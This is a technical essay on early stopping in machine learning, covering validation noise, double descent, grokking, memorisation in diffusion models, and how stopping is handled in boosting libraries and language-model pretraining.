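A small validation set also makes the curve noisy. The standard deviation of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90 percent accuracy, this is 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.3 points for 10,000. With 1,000 examples, it is therefore hard to rank checkpoints that differ by half a point.

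The same noise determines the size of the selection bias described in the first section. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would on average look 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, or about 1.5 points with 1,000 examples. Real checkpoints share the validation examples and most of their mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller. The user may still choose the wrong checkpoint, even with a separate test set for the final report.

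Some rules avoid the cost by using the training data alone. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose one for classifiers whose training labels contain mistakes:

1. After each epoch, record the class the network predicts for every training example.
2. Count the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last few epochs.
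4. Stop when the average has passed its first local minimum and a patience has run out, and restore the weights from that minimum.

The count falls at first, as the network learns the common patterns and its predictions settle. It rises again when the network begins to fit wrong labels, because the weight changes also disturb its predictions for correctly labeled examples. In the experiment that led to the rule, more than half of the correctly labeled examples lost their stable, correct predictions after this point. The count began to rise at about the epoch with the lowest test error. The rule can be applied without knowing which labels are wrong, and it leaves all the data for training.

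Yuan and his co-authors report that the rule works across a range of settings and improves other methods for noisy labels. However, the link between the count and the test error is empirical, and they also describe cases in which the rule fails. The rule relies on the disturbance that wrong labels cause, so it may have nothing to detect when a network is trained on clean labels.

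## Experiments in which longer training helps again

Some experiments have found networks that do almost as well on new data after fitting every training example as they did at their best, and others whose error on new data falls a second time when training continues. The experiments with wrong labels described so far suggested instead that there is a single best stopping time, after which this error only rises, because those networks did best before they had fitted the wrong labels.

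### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly relabeled all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and trained standard image classifiers on them with unchanged settings. A network with 1.6 million weights fitted all the random labels, and its training time grew only by a small constant factor. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78 percent, about the rate of guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training example, but it classified 85.75 percent of the test images correctly.

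A large network trained on random labels reached a training error close to zero, even though no simple function fits random labels. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, this rules out the idea that large networks generalize because training can reach only simple functions. The same procedure can memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels and still find a useful function when the labels are real.

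The network reached 85.75 percent accuracy without early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) or data augmentation. Adding weight decay and data augmentation raised its accuracy to 89.05 percent. To see what early stopping might have contributed, Zhang and colleagues also recorded the best test accuracy at any point in training. Early stopping would not have helped on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network without regularization peaked at 63.16 percent and ended at 59.80. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.57 percent and ended at 67.18.

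Those gains of 3 to 5 points are upper limits, because Zhang and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop. Data augmentation alone raised the final accuracy to 72.95 percent, slightly higher than weight decay with the best stopping time.

When random labels replaced only some of the true ones, the networks fitted all the labels, but test error rose steadily with the share that were random.

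### When interpolation does little harm

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly. Theorists speak of benign overfitting when a model interpolates noisy data and still predicts well.

An invented linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the outcomes of n = 1,000 examples depend on one strong feature, plus noise with variance σ². The data also contain p weak features that carry no information. If p is much larger than n, the model can fit every outcome exactly. Gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest coefficients that do so, which spread the noise thinly over all the weak features. On a new example the weak features take other values, and their small contributions mostly cancel. For Gaussian features, the extra error is about

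σ² · n / (p − n − 1)

With p = 100,000, the test error added by fitting the noise is 1 percent of the noise variance, so even perfect early stopping could reduce the error by only about that much. With p = 1,100, the added error is ten times the noise variance. A model with barely enough features to interpolate has little freedom in how it does so, and it needs large coefficients to fit every noisy outcome.

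The weak features must also have a small total variance, or they absorb part of the signal. If each has a variance of 0.0001, their total variance is 10. The strong feature has a variance of 1, so its squared values sum to about 1,000 over the examples, and its coefficient shrinks by only about 1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues found similar behavior in kernel models that fitted the training labels exactly. On handwritten digits, the test error was 1.2 percent, and adding a penalty did not lower it. On CIFAR-10 images preprocessed by a fixed random network, the error was 17 percent, and a penalty lowered it to 15 percent. By contrast, a diffusion model that fits its training objective exactly can only reproduce its training examples.

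Even when overfitting is benign, a model from earlier in training may be better than the interpolating one. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this with 7,000 images from CIFAR-10. They gave 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs their true labels, and 1,400 automobiles random "cat" or "dog" labels. They trained networks with about 1, 10 or 100 weights per image for 1,500 epochs, and averaged about 30 runs of each.

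As the smaller or shallower networks fitted the randomly labelled automobiles, their errors on new cats and dogs eventually rose. The larger, deeper networks made their fewest errors after they had fitted every automobile, and stopping earlier did not visibly help. The result held when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová changed the loss, added data augmentation and gave the random labels to cats and dogs instead of automobiles. This is an empirical finding about image classifiers.

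### Test error that falls twice

Fitting noise sometimes raises test error for a while, and further training then lowers it again. Nakkiran and colleagues named this epoch-wise double descent, after a similar curve that appears as models grow in size. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers of different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong. The smallest networks could not fit the training data, and their test error fell throughout training. Medium-sized networks did best when training stopped early. In large networks, test error fell, rose until the training error was near zero, and then fell again.

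At 10 percent label noise, some large networks ended training with a lower error than at their first minimum. With clean labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found no second descent over training time in any image or translation task where they looked for one. They regard wrong labels as a stand-in for anything that makes the true pattern hard for the network to express.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how much noise the effect needs. They trained ResNet-18s of four widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10 percent random labels, and averaged ten runs for each combination. The two narrow versions showed little or no second descent. In the two wide ones, including the standard width, the outcome depended on the noise:

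| Wrong labels | Test error over training | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls throughout | Last |
| 2.5% | Small bump, about as large as the usual fluctuations | Last |
| 5% | Falls, rises, falls below the first minimum | Last |
| 10% | Falls, rises, falls but stays above the first minimum | First minimum |

At 7.5 percent noise, the widest network still performed best at the end of training. A stopping rule with a short patience therefore failed only in a middle range of noise. At lower noise there was no early minimum that could make the rule stop too soon, and at higher noise the early minimum was lower than the later one.

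The second descent can also come very late. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent wrong labels. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned only from the correctly labeled images for about 100 epochs. Its test loss then rose until about epoch 7,000, when it began to fall again. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs without a second descent.

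All three networks eventually fit the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, so a close fit does not by itself cause the second descent. Kubo and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses to correctly and wrongly labeled images of the same class. In the layers near the output, these responses diverged during training, so a network could learn the wrong labels without disturbing the right ones. But they diverged about as much in the middle-sized network as in the largest one, so this separation cannot fully explain the second descent either.

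*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks for 4,000 epochs with 20 percent wrong labels and found a second descent only above a certain width, roughly where the networks became able to fit the training data.

### Capacity or learning speed

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the curve by effective model complexity, the number of examples that a training procedure can fit, which increases with longer training. When this number is close to the size of the training set, the network can only just fit the data, and fitting wrong labels distorts the whole function, as with the 1,100 weak features in the linear example. With more training, many solutions fit the data, and gradient descent finds one that fits the wrong labels with less distortion.

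Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) argue instead, in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, that parts of a model learn at different speeds and that each part has its own trade-off between bias and variance. The test error is then the sum of several U-shaped curves with minima at different times. They proved this for linear regression with many more examples than features, where the model never has spare capacity.

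Suppose the slow direction in the earlier two-direction linear example carries as much signal as the fast one, instead of being mostly noise. Let the speeds be 1 and 0.001. In each direction, unlearned signal adds 3 to the prediction error, and fully fitted noise adds 1.

| Training time | Error, fast direction | Error, slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 1.39 | 0.75 | 2.99 | 3.74 |
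| 5 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 3.96 |
| 1,386 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Stopping at the first rise gives an error of 3.74, more than twice the lowest error on this path. Raising the step size in the slow direction a thousandfold puts both minima at t = 1.39. The bump disappears, and the error at that time is 1.50, lower than at any time in the original run. Heckel and Yilmaz proved that aligning the minima this way gives the lowest risk early stopping can reach in their linear model.

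They then tested the idea on two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent random labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, they calculated how strongly each layer's weights affected the predictions at the start of training. The final layer's weights had the strongest effect, so that layer learned faster than the convolutional layers below it. When they gave the final layer a smaller step size, the second descent disappeared and the lowest test error fell. In ResNet-18, reducing the step sizes of the later half of the layers also removed the second descent. They have no theorem for either network, but for two-layer networks they proved an upper bound on the error with the same U-shaped parts. The bound requires an extremely wide network.

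Stephenson and Lee reached a similar view with a different method. After each stage of ordinary training, they replaced the final layer's weights with an estimate of the values that unlimited training would give them. No second descent appeared at any noise level from 0 to 40 percent, and with noisy labels the test error was lower than after ordinary training. In another experiment, they removed fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 directions in which the images varied most. The second descent disappeared, but accuracy fell, which suggests that the network learns useful detail late.

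Stephenson and Lee call the final-layer result a counterexample to the capacity explanation. It is a weak one, because Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that extra complexity might raise or lower the error near the threshold, which allows curves without a bump. The step-size experiments are stronger evidence. Under the capacity explanation, a smaller step size should delay the bump because it slows the growth of capacity, but the bump disappeared instead. Capacity still predicts fairly well where any peak falls, which is usually near the point where training error reaches zero.

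### Grokking

In 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues described a more extreme delay in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on part of each of several tables of simple mathematical operations and held out the rest. Some networks fitted the training entries but stayed at chance on the held-out entries for a long time before reaching perfect accuracy. In the best-known case, division modulo 97, the network fitted the training entries within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy on the held-out entries. Early stopping that checked validation accuracy every 1,000 steps with a patience of 20 would have ended the run after roughly 20,000 steps, before the network had generalized. With smaller training sets, networks needed more steps to generalize.

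Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay in grokking to the size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size falls in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly and then drift slowly toward weights that generalize. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to remove it on the mathematical tasks.

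Grokking also occurs in models other than large neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a kernel method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They could induce it by adding input dimensions with misleading information.

In 2025, Prieto and colleagues identified a numerical reason why some networks fail to grok. Without regularization, a network can keep scaling up its outputs until rounding errors in the final layer stop it from learning. Preventing those errors allowed grokking without weight decay. In the same year, Prakash and Martin reported that a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits reached good test accuracy late in training and lost it much later, while its training accuracy remained perfect. Very long runs can therefore also have a best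 stopping time.

Kubo and colleagues cite reports of grokking in image classifiers and in the pretraining of large language models. They also cite work that treats grokking and epoch-wise double descent as one phenomenon and attributes the difference between them to whether a network learns its rough rules of thumb early or late. None of these reports shows how often grokking occurs in ordinary training, since researchers usually choose the task, the amount of data or the starting weights to produce it.

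The standard examples use clean data, but *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained networks on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers in the training set. A network could memorize the wrong answers and still get every new problem right. With weight decay or dropout, it could learn the rule without memorizing the wrong answers.

### Learning and overfitting on separate time scales

Longer training does not bring a second descent in every model. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed gradient flow in a network with one hidden layer of m units. The outcome depends on a single hidden direction in the inputs, plus noise. If the output weights start small, training has three phases:

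1. In a time that does not depend on m, the network finds the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together.
2. Until the time approaches m, training error falls slowly and test error stays roughly constant.
3. At times of order m and beyond, the network fits the noise. Test error rises, and the network loses the direction it had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

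Fitting noise requires output weights of average size about √m, and these weights grow slowly from a small start. The rest of the network adjusts quickly, as if the output weights were fixed. Capacity therefore grows slowly, and the network learns the pattern long before it can overfit. If the output weights start at order √m, the network skips all or part of the first phase and generalizes worse.

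Larger networks overfit later, the opposite of what one would expect from their number of weights. The comparison holds the ratio of examples to weights fixed, so the larger network also has more data. The error is nearly constant throughout the long second phase, so the exact stopping time matters less and a patience rule should do well. The lowest error comes before interpolation, and Montanari and Urbani conclude that training to interpolation is generally worse than stopping earlier.

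Much of this rests on a method from statistical physics, which they applied to a simplified Gaussian version of the network. Simulations of real two-layer networks matched it well. For the actual network, they proved a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small as long as the time is well below m^(1/4), where m is the number of hidden units. With 10,000 hidden units, this covers times only up to about 10, whereas the approximate theory predicts overfitting at times around 10,000. The analysis also covers only one hidden layer, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's deeper networks did not get worse.

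### Choosing a training time with noisy labels

The share of wrong labels in a dataset is not enough to decide when to stop training. At 10 percent noise, Stephenson and Lee's wide networks did best at the first minimum, while some of Nakkiran and colleagues' networks did best at the end of training, although both groups used the same images and type of network. The difference may come from the optimizer, since Stephenson and Lee used stochastic gradient descent and Nakkiran and colleagues used Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight. *Dive into Deep Learning* advises that early stopping is crucial with noisy labels, but this advice is safer for networks that can only just fit their data than for very large ones.

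Increasing the patience is a poor way to catch a second descent. The test loss of Kubo and colleagues' largest network began to rise at about epoch 100 and did not start falling again until about epoch 7,000, so the patience would have had to exceed 6,900 epochs. A single long run with regular checkpoints is more informative, since the user can compare the early minimum with the end of training on the same validation data. Such a run is worthwhile mainly when the network is large enough to fit all the training labels and the user expects to train similar models many times.

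Adjusting the learning speeds takes less computation than training for thousands more epochs. In Heckel and Yilmaz's convolutional network, a smaller step size for the final layer gave a better model at the early stopping point. However, the user has to find a good ratio of step sizes by trial, and the evidence comes from two networks on one image dataset.

The clearest cases of grokking involve exact rules and few training examples, so grokking gives little reason to train longer on noisy photographs or medical records. On tasks with an exact rule and few examples, validation accuracy at chance is weak evidence that the network will never learn the rule.

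All the double descent experiments here used random wrong labels. Training for a shorter or longer time would not remove systematic mistakes, like the wolves labeled "dog", so the user would do better to correct some of the labels.

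## Early stopping and memorised training data in diffusion models

A diffusion model is meant to generate new data, but one that fits its training objective perfectly produces only copies of its training examples. Users can limit the copying by ending training early or by ending the generation of each sample early.

### How a diffusion model works

Training starts by adding noise to the data in stages. At stage t, a training example x becomes

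xₜ = αx + σε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. As t grows, α falls from 1 toward 0 and σ rises from 0, until almost nothing of the example remains. In a common version, α² + σ² = 1.

Undoing the noise requires the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. It points in the direction in which the data become more likely fastest. A network s learns the score at every noise level by minimizing

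average of ‖σ s(xₜ, t) + ε‖²

over the training examples and many random draws of ε. In effect, the network guesses the noise from the noisy example. Different examples with different noise can lead to the same xₜ, so the best guess is an average and the loss never reaches zero.

To make a sample, the user starts from Gaussian noise and runs the noising stages backwards, often in a few hundred small steps that each move the point along the learned score. Together, these steps transform noise into data, like iterated Gaussianization in reverse.

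### Why a perfect fit copies the training data

The noisy versions of n training examples form a mixture of n Gaussians, one around each example. The exact minimizer of the training loss is the score of this mixture, which researchers call the empirical score:

s(x, t) = (α Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ − x) / σ²

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−‖x − αxᵢ‖² / 2σ²). The score therefore points from x toward a weighted average of the training examples, and the nearest ones count most.

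Suppose a training set contains only the numbers 0 and 1, and the process adds noise without shrinking the data, so α = 1. At x = 0.4 and σ = 1, the weights on 0 and 1 are 0.52 and 0.48, and the score points to a value between them. At the same x with σ = 0.1, the weight on 0 is 0.99995, and the score points almost exactly to 0. As the noise vanishes, every sample ends at 0 or 1.

Training images lie far apart, so one example starts to dominate the empirical score early in the reverse process. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), the empirical score would match the true score everywhere only if the amount of data grew exponentially with the dimension.

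### Ending the reverse process at a positive noise level

The effect of stopping generation early follows in three steps:

1. Start the noising process from the training set. At noise level σ, its density is the mixture p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; αxᵢ, σ²I), where N is the Gaussian density with the given center and covariance.
2. The reverse process with the empirical score undoes the noising process, so it passes through the same densities in the opposite order. Starting it from a pure Gaussian makes a difference that vanishes as the noising process grows longer.
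3. If the reverse process ends at a noise level σ above zero, its output has the density p̂.

Each sample is therefore a training example, shrunk slightly by α, plus Gaussian noise, so the density p̂ is a kernel density estimate with bandwidth σ. *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* (2024) tested this with 100 training examples, ending the reverse process at time 0 or 0.01. Samples from the empirical score were strongly memorised, while samples from the true score appeared independent of the training data.

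A kernel density estimate can work well in one or two dimensions, where the Gaussians around neighboring examples overlap, but with images it produces nothing new. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, noise with σ = 0.01 changes each pixel by about one of the usual 256 brightness levels, so the result looks like a training image. Ending the sampling process at a higher noise level gives a visibly noisy training image. A diffusion model can therefore generate new images only if its network's score differs from the empirical score, and ending training early is one way to get that difference.

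### When good samples and copies appear during training

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets, a standard type of network for diffusion models, on 128 to 32,768 grayscale face photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. They generated 10,000 images at each of 40 points in a training run, and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's internal features for generated and real images, with lower values indicating better quality.

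In networks with 4 million weights, quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of images n. Copies began to appear after about 300n steps:

| Training images | Good samples from step | Copies from about step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 16,384 | 100,000 | 4.9 million |

With fewer than about 330 training images, a network starts copying them before its samples are good, so no stopping time works well. With 1,024 images, a network produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47 percent of its images were copies after 1.62 million steps. The loss on held-out images began to rise somewhat before the copies appeared, so it can serve as a warning. Doubling the network's width halved both the time to good samples and the time to copying, so the number of images needed for a safe window between them stayed about the same.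 These networks had only 1 to 16 million weights.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that the onset of copying grows in proportion to the size of the training set in larger models too. They trained networks with half a billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1 percent of the output for the largest training set and up to 100 percent for smaller ones. With 16,384 images, the FID was lowest, at 5.4, around the onset of copying, when the output still contained no copies. The same proportionality held in a text model with 165 million weights and in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, when it was trained further on up to 8,192 images.

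This proportionality makes it possible to plan a stopping time from runs on small training sets. Favero and colleagues fitted the relation to runs with at most 2,048 images and predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12 percent of the measured value.

Another experiment tested whether a network learns anything specific to its training set before it starts copying training images. Two models were trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces, then generated images from the same starting noise. Before copying began, they produced nearly identical images. Afterwards their images diverged, each moving closer to its own model's training set.

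Stopping training before a diffusion model starts copying its training data does not guarantee good samples. Favero and colleagues trained models on strings from an artificial grammar whose full set of rules takes about 4,096 examples to learn. With 256 examples, the model produced valid strings only when it copied its training examples. With 16,384, more than 85 percent of its strings were valid well before copying began.

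### Why copying takes longer with more data

The delay follows from the spectral filter that describes gradient descent on linear and kernel models. Favero and colleagues split the empirical score into the true score and a remainder, which consists of small, steep fields that each point toward one training example. Kernel models learn the true score at speeds that hardly depend on n, but each of the small fields covers only 1/n of the training data, so the model learns it at a speed of order σ^ν/n, where ν depends on the smoothness of the kernel. Memorizing therefore takes time of at least order n/σ^ν.

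Bonnaire and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by solving the training dynamics of a network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. When the network and the data set are large, its learning speeds fall into two groups. The fast group determines when good samples appear and does not depend on the number of training examples, n. The slow group determines when memorization begins. When the network has far more weights than examples, that time grows in proportion to n.

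*Neural Network-Based Score Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2024) also treats score learning as kernel regression and derives a stopping time from the training data, much like the eigenvalue rule of Raskutti and colleagues. Its stopping time limits the error of the learned score but does not measure how many training examples the model reproduces.

It is less clear whether the onset of copying depends on steps or epochs. With batches of 512 images, 300n steps are about 150,000 epochs for every n, so copying might begin once the network has seen each image often enough. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained on 128 to 512 images with the whole set in every batch, which makes each step one epoch. The onset still grew in proportion to n. In small networks, Favero and colleagues found that copying began after about the same number of steps with small batches as with full ones.

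But Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying, as expected if copying begins after a fixed number of epochs. They used batches of 16 to 128 images and the Adam optimizer, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent in their image experiments. The two sets of experiments barely overlap in batch size, so neither refutes the other. Anyone who changes the batch size should measure the onset of copying again.

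### Why benign overfitting fails in diffusion models

Benign overfitting does not carry over from prediction tasks to diffusion models, argue Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*. They prove that no network of any design can come close to both the empirical score and the true score unless it has a very large training set. In the simplest version of the bound, the number of examples must satisfy

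n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−d′/2)

where σ is the noise level at which the reverse process ends, d is the number of coordinates and d′ is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. With d′ = 30, halving σ multiplies the required number of examples by about 33,000. If the reverse process runs all the way to zero noise, no finite number is enough.

The constants limit what this bound can show about real models. The bound imposes no constraint unless 8σ√d is below 1, which means σ below 0.0023 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates. Farghly and colleagues list 10⁻⁵ as a popular stopping time for the reverse process, which corresponds to σ of about 0.0045 on their time scale. This version of the bound therefore does not rule out benign overfitting at that noise level. The linear analysis and experiments by Farghly and colleagues give more direct evidence.

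The linear analysis assumes Gaussian data with variance 1 in each of d directions, fewer than d training examples, and a score of the form s(x) = −Mx at a single noise level. If α² + σ² = 1, the noisy data also have variance 1, so the correct coefficient in every direction is 1. In directions that the training examples do not cover, the noisy training data contain only the added noise, with variance σ². Training to convergence therefore gives a coefficient of 1/σ² in those directions, and at low noise the model pushes its samples far too strongly toward the span of the training examples.

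In ordinary regression, gradient descent from zero leaves the coefficients at zero in directions the training data do not span, which can be harmless. In a diffusion model, the added noise fills every direction, so the loss has only one minimizer and the optimizer cannot converge to a less harmful one.

Stopping early avoids the problem. In an uncovered direction, the coefficient after training time τ is

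M(τ) = (1 − e^(−2τσ⁴)) / σ²

It passes the correct value of 1 at a time close to 1/(2σ²) and approaches 1/σ² on the much longer time scale of 1/(2σ⁴). The table shows this for three noise levels.

| Noise level σ | Time at which M is correct | Time scale of the complete fit | Squared error after complete training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 62 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 million | 100 million |

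Farghly and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded as the noise level σ falls if the stopping time is of order 1/σ². The best stopping time therefore grows as the noise falls, but a real diffusion model uses one network, with one stopping time, for all noise levels. If the linear model were trained for a time of 5,000 at every noise level, M would be correct at σ = 0.01 but about 63 at σ = 0.1.

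Sharing one network across noise levels also reduces this conflict. Farghly and colleagues show that a linear score that is the same at every noise level behaves as if it had a ridge penalty at low noise. They also trained U-Nets on increasingly wide ranges of noise levels, without giving them the noise level as an input. As the range widened, the test error at its lowest noise level first fell and then rose.

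The main experiment trained U-Nets of seven widths on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a million steps each, with test error measured on 10,000 other images. Among networks trained to their lowest training loss, test error fell and then rose with width, without a second descent. The narrowest networks produced poor images, medium ones produced new images and the widest produced copies of training images. When training stopped early, test error did not grow with width. The experiment used a single small training set, so it does not show how the best stopping time changes with more data.

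### Which measure to stop on

The FID is poor at detecting copies. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and computed the FID of the generated images against both the training images and held-out ones. The two FIDs stayed almost equal throughout training, even as the models began to copy. Both sets come from the same source, so images that are close to one set as a whole are also close to the other. The denoising loss on held-out images does reveal memorization, but it is a poor guide to how good the images look.

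In Marion and Wu's runs, the FID also fell, rose and fell again, so a short patience could stop a run at the first low point. Farghly and colleagues' result concerns the test loss, so this does not contradict it. Marion and Wu tested whether the network learns different noise levels at different speeds, but found no pattern that explained the second fall. They did not see the second fall in similar experiments on ImageNet.

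Larger networks began copying training images sooner but produced better images before that point. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best image quality. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the effect of learning rates. Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in a sharp minimum, and the empirical score is usually such a minimum. That theory describes where training ends, whereas Marion and Wu saw the benefit earlier.

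*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) trained a 3D shape model with 323 million weights on at most 50,000 objects. The model's quality on test prompts stopped improving at about 200,000 steps, and further training only increased memorization.

### Copying in large image models

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled why large diffusion models do not memorize their training data. The data sets are so big that copying would start long after any practical training run ends. If copying started at 300 steps per image, for example, a model trained on 100 million images would not start copying until step 30 billion.

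Yet large models do copy some training images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how Carlini and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion using the captions of heavily duplicated training images. The attack recovered 94 training images by a strict numerical criterion and 109 by visual inspection.

The kernel argument suggests why duplicated images are vulnerable to memorisation. If an image appears k times in a training set of n images, the field around it covers k/n of the data instead of 1/n, so the model learns it about k times as fast. An image that appears 1,000 times among 100 million would be at risk about as early as a single image in a set of 100,000. Stopping before the average onset of memorisation does not protect such images, but removing the duplicates would.

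The onset of memorisation also varies among images without duplicates. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that models reproduce common training examples earlier, on average, than rare ones. Models also reproduce parts of examples before whole ones, so a count of exact copies can still be zero after memorisation has begun.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) prove in *How Diffusion Models Memorize* that if a text-to-image model's loss on one training pair of prompt and image is low enough, its prediction from that prompt is likely to reproduce the image at the first denoising step. The proof assumes that the model makes the best possible predictions. Most text-to-image models also use guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt and so strengthens the pull toward the memorized image. An average loss over thousands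 of held-out images would not reveal a problem with one prompt.

Evidence from ImageNet also complicates the idea that large models avoid copying because their learned score stays smooth. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, added noise to training images and had a large pretrained model remove it. The model returned the original images even when the noise was heavy. Near the training data, larger models also matched the empirical score more closely than smaller ones.

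These models still generate new images because the sampling path soon leaves the thin shells around the training images where the noisy training examples lie. Outside those shells, the learned score differs from the empirical one, and more so in larger models. For such models, the short training time is at most part of why the samples are new, and how the network extends its score to regions it never saw in training also matters.

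## How early stopping is used in working systems

Early stopping on validation data is still a standard option in software for boosted trees. Developers of large language models rarely rely on it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. They usually fix the length of that stage before it starts. They do limit the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions or earn a reward, but validation loss can be a poor guide to how long those stages should last.

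### Gradient-boosted trees

XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used boosting libraries, add one decision tree per round. In both, the user supplies validation data and a patience, counted in rounds. These settings don't use the schedules from boosting theory.

According to XGBoost's *Python Package Introduction*, early stopping uses only the last data set if the user supplies several, and only the last error metric if the user specifies several. The order in which the user lists them can therefore change the model. If the training data comes last, early stopping would be based on the training error, which usually keeps falling, and might never stop the run.

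The main training function returns the model from the final round, not the best one. If the validation score is best at 312 trees and the patience is 10, the returned model has 322 trees, and the user has to request predictions from only the first 312. Ten extra trees usually make little difference, but a patience of several hundred rounds can add enough to matter.

The example code in the same guide monitors a data set called "dtest". Despite the name, anyone who copies the example still needs a separate test set to measure the model's error.

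LightGBM checks every measure on every validation set, ignoring the training data, and stops training when any measure stops improving on any set. A user who monitors both log loss and accuracy may therefore lose useful rounds of training, since log loss often starts to rise while accuracy is still improving. One option limits the check to the first measure, and another sets the minimum improvement required to continue.

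Early stopping has no effect in LightGBM's "dart" mode. In each round, that mode leaves out some earlier trees at random and then rescales them, so deleting the newest trees does not recover an earlier model.

### What ends a pretraining run

The company Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training took 24 days on 384 processors, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended about 20 tokens per weight as the best use of a given amount of computation. SmolLM3 received about 3,700, roughly 190 times as many.

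A developer may accept that expense because a small model costs less to run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains that the company trained StarCoder2, an earlier code model, for longer because it recognized that small models with long training might be more valuable than one large model.

The playbook also criticizes projects that start with a block of processors, such as 100 for three months, and choose an arbitrary model size to fill it. This is one company's account, so it does not show how common the practice is or whether the resulting models would have improved with more training.

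One reason a patience rule is unsuitable for pretraining is that most large language models see their training text only about once. Each batch is new to the model, so its loss on that batch, measured before the update, estimates its loss on unseen text. As long as the text does not repeat, the model has little opportunity to overfit it.

SmolLM3's learning rate stayed constant for most of the run and then fell steadily to zero over the last 10 percent of the steps. The loss usually drops during that final phase, so the developer has to decide in advance when it will begin. An early-stopping rule that ended the run during the constant phase would miss this drop and produce a worse model than a shorter run with a complete schedule.

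### Repeating a limited supply of text

Overfitting becomes a concern when there is too little text and a model must train on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion weights, on repeated web text. They did not stop early because they wanted to see how much the models would overfit. Their largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

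They summarized the value of repetition in a formula. After R epochs over U different tokens, the model has learned about as much as from this many fresh tokens:

U + 15U (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))

Under the formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and unlimited repetition would be worth 16. The formula assumes that extra epochs can be useless but never harmful, which is wrong for long runs. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the loss of models trained for 44 epochs rose midway through training.

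The harm is clearer with less text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model for 100 epochs on about a fortieth of the recommended amount of data. Its validation loss was lowest at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the run, ending well above its level after one epoch.

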